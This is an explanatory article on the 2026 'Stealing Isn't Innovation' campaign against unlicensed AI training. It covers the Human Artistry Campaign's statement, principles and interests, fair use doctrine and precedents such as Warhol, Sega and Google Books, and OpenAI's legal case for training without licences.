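# The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" Campaign and the Dispute over Training AI on Copyrighted Work

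## The January 2026 launch and the copyright rules it invokes

"Stealing Isn't Innovation" is an American advocacy campaign against AI companies that build their products from creative work without the owners' permission. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' unions, trade groups and copyright owners, launched it on January 22, 2026, with the signatures of about 800 actors, musicians, writers and other artists. The campaign targets generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from a large body of existing work. During this learning process, called training, the developer's computers work through copies of existing works and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts such material well. The signatories object that some of the largest developers made those copies without asking or paying, and they want the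 companies to license the work instead. Many developers reply that US law already allows the copying under a doctrine called fair use.

### January 22

The coalition had lined up the New York Times and other media organisations as partners before the launch, according to script.ie's advance notice, *Human Artistry Campaign*. IP CloseUp's *Celeb and Other Creators Denounce A.I. Theft* (2026) recorded that the campaign's ads ran on the front page of the Times and throughout the rest of the edition on launch day, and again over the following days. One filled a whole page. The paper's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, publicly backed the campaign and spoke of "the systematic theft of our work by A.I. companies". The Times has a stake in the dispute because it is suing several of those companies, and IP CloseUp could not establish how much of the advertising space the paper had paid for. Hundreds of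 news publishers had run ads in an earlier campaign asking Washington to make technology companies pay for content, as announced in News/Media Alliance's *News Media Publishers Run Coordinated Ad Campaign*.

For the launch, creators in different fields also coordinated to post the same banner of television static on social media on the same day. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, told its members to expect "a visual traffic jam of static" when they logged in, and to look out for the same message in certain newspapers and at their local bus station. Moiya McTier, a senior adviser to the coalition, said in the launch press release that the static stood for the future if AI developers carry on as they are, "bland and devoid of human creativity". Allegro, the New York musicians' union magazine, reprinted the release as *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026).

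Most press coverage led with the actors, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Kristen Bell. Johansson had already fought AI companies over the use of her voice and likeness. The musicians included R.E.M., Cyndi Lauper, Chaka Khan and Questlove, and Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) also lists Aimee Mann and MGMT. Among the writers were George Saunders, Jonathan Franzen, Jodi Picoult, Scott Turow and *Breaking Bad* creator Vince Gilligan. The novelist Andrea Bartz, lead plaintiff in the authors' suit against the AI company Anthropic, also signed. Photographers were represented largely by their associations, the American Society of Media Photographers and Professional Photographers of America, though PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* also named the visual artist Salomon Ligthelm.

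Sony Music Group also issued a statement of support, reposted as *Sony Music Group Joins Industry Push for Ethical AI*. The German authors' rights group Initiative Urheberrecht backed the campaign five days after the launch in *Stealing isn't innovation!* (2026).

### Why the number of signatories varies

Reports of the campaign put the number of supporters anywhere from 700 to more than 1,000. Most of the first-day differences arose because the count grew during the day. An early version of TheWrap's report, *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and Joseph Gordon-Levitt Among 700 Supporters*, gave "over 700". The updated version, *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*, explained that the campaign had begun with 700 and passed 800 that Thursday. The technology site The Verge wrote "around 800", in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *'Stealing Isn't Innovation'*.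 Some outlets never updated their figures, and IP CloseUp still gave "more than 700" on January 27.

The later and larger figures are harder to compare because they do not all count the same thing. The safe figure for launch day is the "nearly 800 individual creators" reported that day in IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft*. On February 20, *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, by Hogg and Garcia (2026), two policy analysts critical of the campaign, put the number at nearly 1,000 artists. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, who defends the campaign, gave a total of "over 1,000" on March 11 in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026), but he counted organisations as well as people. Organisations had been on the list from early on, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA,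 the NewsGuild and the NFL Players Association. The list did grow between January and March, but some of the last increase, from nearly 1,000 to over 1,000, may be unions and associations that the earlier counts left out.

The campaign's supporters often mention more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, which causes confusion because those musicians took part in an earlier British protest. Sony cited that protest in its statement as the inspiration for the American one.

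### The statement and the press release

The artists signed a statement only a few sentences long. In it, they praise America's creative community as a source of jobs and exports, then accuse "some of the biggest tech companies" of using creators' work to build AI platforms "without authorization or regard for copyright law". They call this "theft – plain and simple". They credit other AI companies with acting responsibly through licensing deals and partnerships, and conclude that the country can have fast-moving AI and still respect creators' rights.

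In the statement, the campaign accuses some AI companies and presents others as the example to follow, so headlines that called it "anti-AI" overstated its position. The statement also contains no legislative demand, as Hogg and Garcia pointed out. But in a second short text, which invited other creators to join, the campaign accused "Big Tech" of trying to change the law so that it could keep taking American artists' work. The advance notice on script.ie warned more specifically of proposals in Congress to exempt AI training from copyright.

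The coalition's press release is several times longer than the artists' statement and much angrier. MLex's *Human Artistry Campaign launches advocacy effort* (2026) carried it as an official statement on the day of the launch. In it, the coalition refers to "illegal mass harvesting" and makes several predictions that the artists' statement does not. It argues that unlicensed training will eliminate American jobs, weaken American cultural influence abroad, fill the internet with "AI slop" (low-quality material that AI generates in bulk), and lead to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety.

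Reporters often confused the statement the artists signed with the press release. Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI*, for instance, credited "the group" of artists with the press release's passage about slop and American competitiveness. Franzen or Lauper may well agree with that passage, but the statement they signed was a complaint about permission and payment. A reader can accept that complaint while doubting the press release's forecast about model collapse, or the other way round.

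In the press release, the coalition also wrote that creators must keep "the right to opt out of GenAI training altogether", a phrase that is easy to misread. In most policy debates, an opt-out rule lets a company use a work unless its owner objects, which is close to the opposite of what the campaign wants. Because the coalition also demands licensing, the phrase makes better sense as a right to refuse, under which developers must ask first and artists may say no at any price.

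### What a developer copies, and when

To train a model on a novel, a developer first needs the text as a file. It may buy a printed copy and scan it, collect the text from a website with an automated program (scraping), download it from a pirate library, or get it from the publisher under a contract. Each method produces a copy. Engineers then clean the file, remove page numbers, discard duplicates, and convert the words into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a language model works with. These steps make more copies, which the developer may store for years and reuse for later models.

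To train the model, the computer then loads a passage of the novel into memory, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the novelist actually wrote. If that probability was 10%, the error is about 2.3; at 50% it is about 0.7. The software then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens from millions of sources, so any one novel contributes a tiny share of the total. For many image generators, the developer instead adds random noise to a copied picture and trains the model to predict the noise. The model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture.

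Training produces a very large table of numbers. The table doesn't contain the original files, and the model runs without access to them. Even so, a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training material nearly word for word, especially passages that appeared many times in the data, which puts another copy on the user's screen.

Copying can therefore occur when the developer acquires a work, when it prepares and trains on the work, and when the finished model produces output. Hogg and Garcia complain that the campaign never says which of these is the theft, and they do raise different legal questions, such as whether the work came from a pirate site, whether training has a purpose of its own, and whether a particular output resembles a particular book. The artists' statement is about using work "to build AI platforms", which fits acquisition and training but not output. In the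 press release, the coalition also objects to output, saying that AI-made copies "compete directly with the original".

### What copyright covers

US copyright protects original expression fixed in a lasting form, such as a manuscript, a recording or a photograph. Protection begins as soon as the work exists. The owner has the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute and adapt the work and, for most kinds of work, to perform or display it in public. The reproduction right matters most here because each step of training described above involves making copies.

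Copyright does not protect facts, ideas, methods or styles. If a reporter writes about a bridge collapse, anyone may repeat the date, the cause and the number of dead, but the reporter or the newspaper owns the wording. A band may imitate R.E.M.'s sound as long as it does not copy R.E.M.'s melodies, lyrics or recordings. Copyright also does not cover a performer's voice or face as such, though other laws govern their use. Copyright expires too, so developers may train on Jane Austen's novels without permission.

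This boundary explains why the two sides describe the same process so differently. A developer can say that its model extracts what copyright doesn't protect, such as the patterns of language and the look of a genre. An artist can answer that the company copied the whole protected work to do so. Both can be right. For example, an AI-generated song in an artist's style may not infringe copyright, though the developer's earlier copy of the artist's album might.

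A licence is permission to use a work in stated ways, usually for money. It can cover a single photograph or magazine issue, or a label's entire catalogue for both AI training and output over several years. The rightsholder grants the licence, and is often not the artist. A studio normally owns the films its employees make, and musicians and authors commonly sign rights over to labels and publishers. Complete Music Update noted that creators and corporate rightsholders broadly agree that AI companies must get licences and pay, but that their interests may diverge once the money arrives.

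### The four factors of fair use

Fair use, the defence AI developers mainly rely on, permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Judges decide each case by weighing together the four factors Congress wrote into the Copyright Act of 1976. No set number of words or percentage of a picture is always safe to copy.

A dispute over a portrait of the musician Prince shows how they work, and it happens to turn on a licence as well. In 1984 the magazine *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 for permission to use her photograph of Prince, once, as a reference for an illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration and then, without telling Goldsmith, a series of further portraits from the same photograph. After Prince died in 2016 the Warhol Foundation licensed one of those, an orange one, to the magazine's parent company for $10,000. Goldsmith received nothing. In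 the litigation that followed, a federal appeals court went through all four factors and decided each of them in her favour:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, that is, whether it gives the copied work a new purpose or character. The court found that Warhol's version remained recognisably her photograph in another style.
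2. The nature of the copied work. Creative works get stronger protection than factual ones, and unpublished works stronger than published ones. Goldsmith's photograph was both creative and unpublished.
3. The amount copied, in proportion to the whole and in importance. Nobody owns Prince's face, but Warhol had taken the particular image of it that Goldsmith made.
4. Market harm, the effect of the copying on the market for the original or on its value. Collectors of Warhols were not her customers. Magazines that wanted a picture of Prince were, and the Foundation had sold to one of them.

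The Supreme Court considered only the first factor and ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith in 2023. The majority reasoned that both images served the same purpose in that transaction, since each was a portrait of Prince used to illustrate a magazine story about him. The ruling alarmed many artists. *Art After Warhol* (Tang, 2024) describes how the dissenting justices and much of the later commentary warned of existential consequences for contemporary art, which has come to depend on copying. Artists need fair use too, so a ruling that narrows it for AI companies may also narrow it for collage-makers and documentary filmmakers.

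For training, two of the factors are fairly easy to describe. The works are often highly creative, and developers generally copy them whole. The parties dispute the other two factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. They disagree about whether making a model that writes is a new use of a novel or just a more roundabout way to produce text that people will read instead of it. They also disagree about what counts as market harm. Few people dispute that a chatbot harms an author if it recites her book and costs her sales. It is less clear whether she can also claim the licence fee that the developer never paid, or the loss of readers to large numbers of new machine-written books that copy nothing from hers.

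### "Theft" and infringement

In their statement, the artists call all this theft, but artists who go to court sue for copyright infringement, which means that someone exercised one of the owner's exclusive rights without permission or a valid defence. Unlike a victim of theft, Franzen still has his novels after a developer copies them, but he may have lost income or control over their use.

American law has been inconsistent about whether copyright infringement is theft. In 1985 the Supreme Court threw out a man's convictions for transporting stolen goods, in this case bootleg Elvis Presley records, because infringement does not easily equate with theft. Twenty years later, in a case about file-sharing software, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that deliberate unlawful copying is as much a taking of property as ordinary theft. Congress named a 1997 statute on criminal copyright infringement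 the No Electronic Theft Act. Half a year before the campaign began, a Senate subcommittee on crime held a hearing on AI training titled *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025). The campaign's language was therefore already familiar in Washington, and its moral and political charge is easy to understand. It accuses AI companies of taking people's work without asking and profiting from it.

A court needs more than that, but an owner who proves infringement can ask it to order the copying stopped and to award damages. If the owner registered the work in time, damages can run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, so the total can be very large for a company that has copied millions of books. But under the statute a fair use "is not an infringement". If a judge accepts that defence for a given act of training, the developer owes nothing for it, even if it never asked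 permission.

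## The Human Artistry Campaign and its case against unlicensed training

By January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign had been asking AI developers to license their training material for almost three years. It launched on March 16, 2023 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The launch event was a panel discussion with the songwriters Dan Navarro and Jessy Wilson and the technology researcher Erin Reilly. The founding announcement, RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), put the coalition's membership at more than 40. Within weeks it had over 70 members, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’*, and the new ones included music groups from Argentina, Austria, Canada and Germany. The coalition's website listed about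 184 members in November 2024, and it still reported roughly 180 in 2026.

### Who set it up and who runs it

The coalition began in the music business. Music Business Worldwide's *Cyndi Lauper, Bonnie Raitt and other artists join AI licensing campaign* names two trade associations, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), as its founders. The RIAA represents more than 1,600 record companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, and the NMPA's members own or manage the rights in songs. Complete Music Update describes the coalition as "instigated by the US record industry". The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, describes a wider partnership that also included SAG-AFTRA and the royalty collector SoundExchange. Both accounts could be true if the labels and publishers had the idea and then recruited the others.

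The campaign's funders aren't public. In November 2024 its website listed its principles and members but no funders, officers or legal form. Its most visible representative is its senior adviser, Moiya McTier, an astrophysicist and folklorist. Her speakers' agency, WWSG, calls her the campaign's lead spokesperson and lobbyist in *AI Regulation Isn't Dead in D.C. But It's Close*.

The RIAA does at least some of the campaign's work. *The Recording Industry Association Of America (RIAA) Elevates Two Executives*, a reposted report of promotions at the association, lists support for the campaign among the duties of one of its communications strategists. In a letter to the US Copyright Office, RIAA (2024) also endorsed a legal paper that Joshua Matz, a partner at a law firm, wrote for the campaign. This does not prove that the RIAA funds the campaign, but the campaign is clearly not a spontaneous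 movement of artists.

### What the members would gain

More than half of the members on the 2024 list are music organisations, including record-industry groups from Finland, Brazil and Taiwan. The Directors Guild of America and the film crews' union IATSE are also members, but the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, is not on the list. All the members want developers to pay for a licence. How much a licensing rule would help each member depends mostly on who owns the copyright.

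The rightsholders' trade groups have the most direct interest. The RIAA, the NMPA, the Association of American Publishers and the News/Media Alliance represent companies with large catalogues, and a developer that needs permission would have to go to those companies first. A major label can supply a music generator with many recordings under a single contract. Royalty collectors would have new payments to administer. In the headline of its launch announcement, SoundExchange (2023) said it joined to protect royalty payments.

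Associations such as the Authors Guild, the Graphic Artists Guild and Professional Photographers of America represent many creators who own at least some of their copyrights. A licensing rule would let those creators charge for AI training on their work or refuse it. The right to refuse may matter more to them than the money, because one illustrator's portfolio adds very little to a collection of millions of pictures. Illustrators would probably have to license their work as a group to earn much.

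Unions are in a weaker position. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 performers and media workers, and most of them do not own the films and programmes they appear in. If a studio licensed a film for training, it would collect the fee, and the actors would get a share only if their contracts provided for one. A licensing rule would give the unions something to bargain over, and it might protect some jobs if the cost of training material made AI substitutes more expensive. The bargaining can also lead to lawsuits. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a founding member of the campaign, sued Universal and Warner, two of the RIAA's largest members, over their deals with AI music companies.

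The coalition includes the players' unions of American baseball, football and ice hockey as well as songwriters. Athletes rarely own the footage of their games, so a rule about copyrighted training material would do little for them. But companies pay to use their names, faces and voices, and the coalition's principles cover those too.

AppleInsider's *Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign suggests that there's an ethical way* concludes that the recording industry simply wants its cut and that artists are "a convenient face" for the movement. That is unfair to the many authors and photographers in the coalition who own what they sell. But the worry is reasonable for recorded music, because requiring developers to license recordings doesn't by itself ensure that the money reaches the people who played on them.

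### The seven principles

The coalition's founding principles are much more favorable to AI than its 2026 press release. In the first principle, the members place AI in a long line of musical technologies, from piano rolls to drum machines, and welcome its use for tasks like recommending songs and processing payments. The second principle is that human work will remain essential, because people relate most deeply to art that comes from someone's lived experience.

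The third and fourth principles contain the coalition's demands about training. The fifth is that copyright should protect only human creativity, not material that a machine generates alone. This would also apply to the coalition's own members, so a label that released a wholly machine-made track could not use copyright to stop others from copying it. The sixth is that developers should keep complete records of the works they use and label content that AI alone has generated. Records matter because owners can't ask to be paid for a use they don't know about. The coalition has since supported a July 2026 programme, announced in RIAA's *Press Statements*, to label generative AI in individual recordings. The seventh principle is that creators should take part when governments make AI policy.

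The third principle is the core of the campaign. It requires developers to get the copyright owner's permission for everything they use in training, under what the coalition calls "free-market licensing", and creators and owners must keep exclusive control over how others use their work. A developer that builds on someone else's finished model must also make sure that the owners approved and licensed the material used in that model. A small company that adapts a freely available model would therefore need to know what went into it years earlier, and often it has no way to find out. The principle also requires consent and payment for specific uses of a performer's or athlete's voice or likeness.

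The heading of the licensing principle changed after the launch. In 2023 the coalition asked for authorisation, licensing and compliance with state and federal law. By November 2024, the heading in the Human Artistry Campaign's *Core Principles for Artificial Intelligence Applications* called for authorisation and free-market licensing "from all rightsholders". That standard is demanding in music because a recorded song normally involves at least two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and several co-writers with different publishers may share the first. Under the new wording, a developer that had a deal with the label would still need one with every other rightsholder.

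"Free-market" also rules out a compulsory licence, under which the law lets anyone use a work for a set fee and the owner cannot refuse. Congress created such a licence in 1909, at two cents a roll, when piano rolls threatened composers' income, so the coalition's first example of a welcome technology came under the kind of arrangement it now wants to avoid. SoundExchange, a founding member, collects money under a modern compulsory licence for internet and satellite radio, and half of that money goes to performers without passing through the label. A free-market deal doesn't guarantee performers that direct payment. Labels have good reason to prefer free-market licensing because they can set the price and turn buyers away, but performers who don't own their recordings have less reason to prefer it.

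The fourth principle is that governments should create no new exemptions that let AI developers use creative work without permission or payment. The coalition argues that such "special shortcuts" would harm livelihoods, damage creators' brands and discourage investment in new work. In a joint filing on the US government's AI Action Plan, RIAA (2025) and other music groups in the coalition also asked the administration to oppose foreign exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The coalition has reworded this principle too since 2023, and it now also opposes exemptions from the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. By the time of that change, it was also campaigning for a federal law against unauthorised AI imitations of people.

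The third principle requires developers to get permission, and the fourth opposes new government exemptions. If the courts decide that training is fair use, developers will be free to train without permission, but no government will have broken the fourth principle. Fair use is not a new exemption, because judges were already applying it in the nineteenth century. The coalition states the need for permission without exceptions and does not mention fair use in its principles.

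### The argument of 2026

The coalition became more combative in October 2024, when it collected signatures for a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods. Hypebot's *Human Artistry Campaign seeks signatures for AI Training statement* (2024) put the number of signatures at more than 13,500. The coalition spelled out the reasoning behind that sentence in its press release of January 2026, which Allegro reprinted. In order, the premises are:

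1. AI companies have copied a massive amount of creative work without permission or payment. This is a claim of fact, to which the coalition adds a legal claim, that the copying was illegal, and a moral one, that it was theft.
2. What the models produce competes directly with the original works. This is an economic claim.
3. Creators therefore lose income, and with it the means and the incentive to make new work. This is also economic.
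4. AI slop spreads, new human work to train on runs short, and models degrade. This is a technical claim with an economic one inside it.
5. The United States loses jobs, cultural influence and its lead in AI. This is an economic and political forecast.
6. AI companies have already signed many licensing deals, so licensing is feasible. This is an economic claim, though the coalition draws a legal conclusion from it as well.

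The coalition concludes that developers must license what they train on, and that doing so "isn't optional, but consistent with established law".

Hardly anyone disputes that the copying took place. The courts have not settled whether it was legal, though the coalition writes as if they had. The campaign's moral claim does not depend on the courts, but supporters make it in two ways. The artists' statement treats any unauthorised use of people's work as theft. The Authors Guild's *Join Us Today StealingIsntInnovation* objects that AI takes a book its author spent years writing and then competes with the author, which the Guild calls exploitation. The two versions lead to different judgments if a company trains a model on unlicensed novels only to detect plagiarism. The artists' statement seems to condemn that, but the Guild's complaint mostly doesn't apply, since a plagiarism detector doesn't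 compete with novelists for readers.

The coalition's press release objects to "AI-made copies", but most of what a model produces is not a copy under copyright law. Michael Nash, an executive at Universal Music, made the complaint more carefully in a 2023 article quoted by Music Business Worldwide. Nash wrote that AI sometimes produces outright fakes but more often "a flood of imitations", which dilute the market and make original music harder to find. This theory, which lawyers now call market dilution, describes the worry about competition better than an objection to copies does, but it is harder to use in court because copyright has never protected authors from competition as such.

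The coalition's prediction that American creators "soon won't be able to afford to continue producing original works" draws on the traditional American justification for copyright, which is that exclusive rights encourage authors to produce more work for the public. For the prediction to come true, AI has to reduce creators' income, and creators then have to produce less. Evidence of the first would not establish the second. Many poets and musicians earn almost nothing from their art and continue anyway, but an illustrator who lives on commissions and loses half of them may have to find another job. The prediction is therefore more plausible for people who create full time for hire than for creative work in general. This difference matters when interpreting the evidence on income, which a later section examines.

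The coalition appeals to the developers' self-interest by warning of model collapse. It warns that the supply of training material could deteriorate as AI output crowds the internet and discouraged creators add less new work to it. A later section covers research on whether models trained on such material degrade. Even if they do, licensing would address only part of the problem. Payment might keep people making new work, but a fully licensed model can produce slop as quickly as an unlicensed one. The coalition's best answer is that a licence defines which uses it allows, so a label could forbid customers to upload generated songs in bulk. It is far from certain that labels will insist on such terms, since they may be earning money from each generated song.

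The warning about American strength depends mostly on the earlier forecasts. If creators keep working, the country keeps its cultural influence, which the coalition calls "soft power", and if models do not degrade, this particular threat to its lead in AI disappears. The warning also serves as a political response to AI companies, which tell Washington that licensing would slow them down in a race with China. The coalition replies that the country needs its creators to win. The section on Congress covers the evidence for both positions.

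When the campaign launched, the AI music service Udio had recently settled lawsuits from Universal and Warner and agreed to license their music. Two days before the launch, it also signed a licensing deal with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. These agreements are good evidence that licensing can work in recorded music, where a few companies control much of the catalogue, but weaker evidence that it can work for photographs or web pages, which have millions of separate owners.

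The coalition also argues that the deals show that AI companies "know the law and recognize the market". That doesn't follow, because a company may sign a licence to end an expensive lawsuit or to get cleaner files and still believe that it could legally have trained without one.

A reader commenting on IPWatchdog's report of the launch argued that if companies keep signing licences while others train for free, then free training has not destroyed the market for licences, and the campaign's claim of harm is false. That conclusion does not follow, because owners may be selling fewer licences, or selling them for less, than they would if every developer had to buy one. The harm that the coalition stresses most is also competition from AI output, which could be severe even if the licence market were thriving. Still, pointing to a healthy licensing market makes it harder for the coalition to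 argue that unlicensed training has ruined that market.

The argument does not need all six premises. Someone who believes that using a person's work requires that person's consent needs only the first, and would object to unlicensed training even if it made artists richer. For people who mainly want a steady supply of good art or good training material, the argument works only if the forecasts are right, and they might be just as happy with a tax on AI companies that paid for grants to artists. The coalition combines the two arguments, which helps it attract supporters but leaves it somewhat vulnerable. It holds that existing law already requires licences, so on training it mainly asks Congress to leave copyright alone. If the courts finally rule that training is fair use, the coalition will need Congress to change the law, and its case will depend far more on the economic forecasts.

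### Prior permission and the right to opt out

In its press release, the coalition calls for both licensing and a right for creators to opt out of training. If developers have to ask first, it is hard to see what the opt-out right adds, since an artist can already keep her work out by not replying to the request.

The most likely meaning is still a right to refuse, which would rule out a compulsory licence and match the "exclusive control" in the third principle. The coalition also writes that creators must "retain" the right, as if they already had it. On this reading the two demands are consistent, and "opt out" is just a poor choice of words.

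The sentence can also be read as giving creators a right against their own labels and publishers. The coalition's principles refer to "creators and copyright owners", but this sentence mentions only creators. If a label owns a singer's recordings and licenses its whole catalogue to an AI company, the company has met the demand for a licence, though the singer may not have heard about the deal. A right to withdraw would give the singer a say that copyright alone does not provide. It would also fit McTier's stated goal, quoted in CES's *Moiya McTier*, that creatives should "get to choose how they engage with AI".

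But some of the coalition's members would consider a right to withdraw too weak. In June 2026, 31 organisations of musicians, songwriters and managers published an open letter to labels and publishers, reprinted in Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. At least eight of the signatories are on the Human Artistry Campaign's member list. The 31 groups complained that labels were including artists in AI deals by default. Just as the labels want AI companies to get consent first, the groups demanded that each artist "actively and specifically consent" before being included.

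The European Union has an opt-out rule in the usual policy sense, under which companies may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The owner has to know about the rule and object in a machine-readable form. The objection may also come too late, because a developer can delete its copy of a novel but has no simple way to remove what a finished model has learned from it. The coalition almost certainly doesn't want such a rule, since IPWatchdog's article defending the campaign describes its core principle as licensing between "willing buyers and sellers", and an owner who has merely failed to object isn't a willing seller. A legislator seeking a compromise could still quote the press release in support of an opt-out law, which the coalition could have prevented by writing "refuse" instead.

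## The AI developers' case for training without licences

AI developers have signed licences with some copyright owners, but many deny that the law requires them to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has argued this in the most detail. On September 4, 2026, it filed two briefs, each titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), asking a federal court in New York to rule in its favour without a trial. One responds to a group of authors that includes Jonathan Franzen and Jodi Picoult, who both signed the campaign's statement, and the other responds to the New York Times and other news publishers. Microsoft, which the Times is also suing, denied that its Copilot assistant produces commercial substitutes for the paper's work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Three days before OpenAI filed its briefs, the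 US Department of Justice told the same court, in essence, that training language models on copyrighted work is fair use, as the copyright scholar Matthew Sag reported.

### The "impossible" statement

The developers' most quoted statement on the subject predates the campaign. In December 2023, a British House of Lords committee asked OpenAI how it could build models without copyrighted data, and the company replied that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Critics have treated the statement as a confession ever since, and Engadget contrasted it with the artists' demands when the campaign launched.

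In context, the claim is only about using copyrighted work and leaves open whether developers should pay for it. OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) says that copyright covers nearly everything people write or draw, including forum posts and scraps of code, so a developer that avoided all of it would be left mostly with books and drawings more than a century old. In the same answer, OpenAI listed licensed material as one of its three sources of training data and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press.

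Needing copyrighted work does not by itself justify taking it for free. A developer also has to show that the law requires no licence, or that nobody could obtain all the licences. OpenAI argues both in its 2025 and 2026 filings.

### Taking only what nobody owns

OpenAI's legal argument begins with the limits of copyright. "Nobody owns facts, just as nobody owns language, grammar, or style," OpenAI wrote to the court in the news cases. It then argues that training takes only this unowned material. In the authors' case, it described the purpose of training as deriving "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns" from language. Its best evidence is that its engineers grade a model by how well it predicts text they kept out of training. OpenAI compares this to a student sitting an exam with questions she has not seen before. A model that had only memorised its training data would do badly, so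 the company evidently wants the model to learn something more general.

This is good evidence of what OpenAI was trying to do, but weaker evidence of what the model took from the works. A model can do well on new text and still have memorised some of its training text. A good novel also provides useful patterns partly because of how its author chose and ordered the words, and copyright protects those choices in any given passage. OpenAI would answer that the model blends the habits of millions of writers and that no single writer owns the way to build suspense. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls training a "non-expressive" use, meaning that a machine analyses the work and no reader receives the author's expression.

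### Sega and Google Books

A developer must copy a protected work to extract the material that anyone is free to use, even if it keeps nothing else. Developers rely on two older rulings to defend those intermediate copies.

The first is *Sega v. Accolade*, from 1992. Sega sold the Genesis game console without publishing the technical details a cartridge needed to run on it. Accolade, a rival game publisher, discussed a licence with Sega but gave up because Sega wanted to be the exclusive manufacturer of Accolade's games. Accolade then bought a console and three Sega games, copied the programs, translated the machine code into something its engineers could read, and worked out the requirements. It used what it learned to sell its own games for the Genesis. A federal appeals court in California held that the copying was fair use, since Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the parts of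 the code that copyright did not protect and no other way to reach them. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, but the court did not treat that as a reason to reject fair use.

The parallel with AI is close. Accolade copied whole works in private, extracted something nobody owned, and sold new products that competed with the originals, after failing to agree on a licence. But software gets weaker protection than a novel because it is partly functional, and Accolade wanted a fairly small set of technical rules. It had also paid for the cartridges. The Copyright Alliance (2025), a lobby group for copyright owners, disputed Meta's reliance on *Sega* in a brief supporting authors who had sued the company.

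The Google Books ruling of 2015 matters more in New York because it came from the appeals court that the judge there must follow. Google had borrowed millions of books from libraries and scanned them whole without asking the authors. Users could search the full text but saw at most three snippets of three lines per search. The Authors Guild sued, as it has now sued OpenAI. Its experts pieced together up to 16% of a book from snippets, but the court still found fair use. It accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, but said the effect had to be meaningful or significant to count. OpenAI argues that its own position is stronger, since Google showed verbatim text on purpose, while OpenAI tries to prevent ChatGPT from doing so.

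Google's search tool, however, only helped readers find existing books, whereas a chatbot can write a thriller that a reader might buy instead of one by John Grisham, another of the plaintiffs. OpenAI replies that competition from a book that copies nothing is not a harm under copyright law, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Authors cannot demand payment from younger novelists who learned by reading their work. This is the developers' answer to the theory of market dilution, and it fits the older cases well, though none of them involved a machine that could produce so many competing books. OpenAI's economist also compared the sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with those of books not used in training, and found no significant difference. Most of these authors are famous, so the result is only weak evidence about novelists whose readers don't look for them by name.

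Another difference is that Google got its books from libraries, while OpenAI downloaded collections from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI argues that the download was one step in a single fair use and that judges should not examine it separately. That argument is in tension with the advice it gave the British government in February 2025. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) asked for a broad copyright exception for AI training and suggested three conditions: developers should use "lawfully obtained copies", should not pass those copies on or reuse them for other purposes, and should take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output. OpenAI was proposing a new law for another country, so it did not strictly contradict itself, but it did describe lawful access as a condition that developers could accept.

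Developers gained another helpful precedent in April 2026, when the US Court of Appeals for the 3rd Circuit sided with UpCodes, a company that had used copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026) cautioned in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* that the ruling may be harder to apply to AI than the companies hope. OpenAI also relies on two California trial court rulings about training on books, which a later section covers.

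### Asking everyone

The developers' practical argument is that training requires too many works to license individually. OpenAI says a useful language model needs from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words. Much of this text comes from an index of billions of web pages compiled by the non-profit Common Crawl. Many of those pages have no named author or contact address. Even when the owner is easy to find, OpenAI says, negotiating would cost far more than one work adds to the model.

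George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* has 305,507 words, or about one word in every 33 million in a training collection of 10 trillion. If a developer set aside a billion dollars for licences and divided it by word count, Martin's share for the book would be about $30, which is less than a lawyer would charge to negotiate the contract.

But dividing by word count almost certainly undervalues books. OpenAI sought out collections of books because it wanted larger and more varied training data, and an edited novel is presumably worth more per word than a comment thread. A developer can also license thousands of books from one publisher in a single negotiation. The argument is therefore very strong for the open web but much weaker for a large publisher or record label, and it does not justify training without any licences at all.

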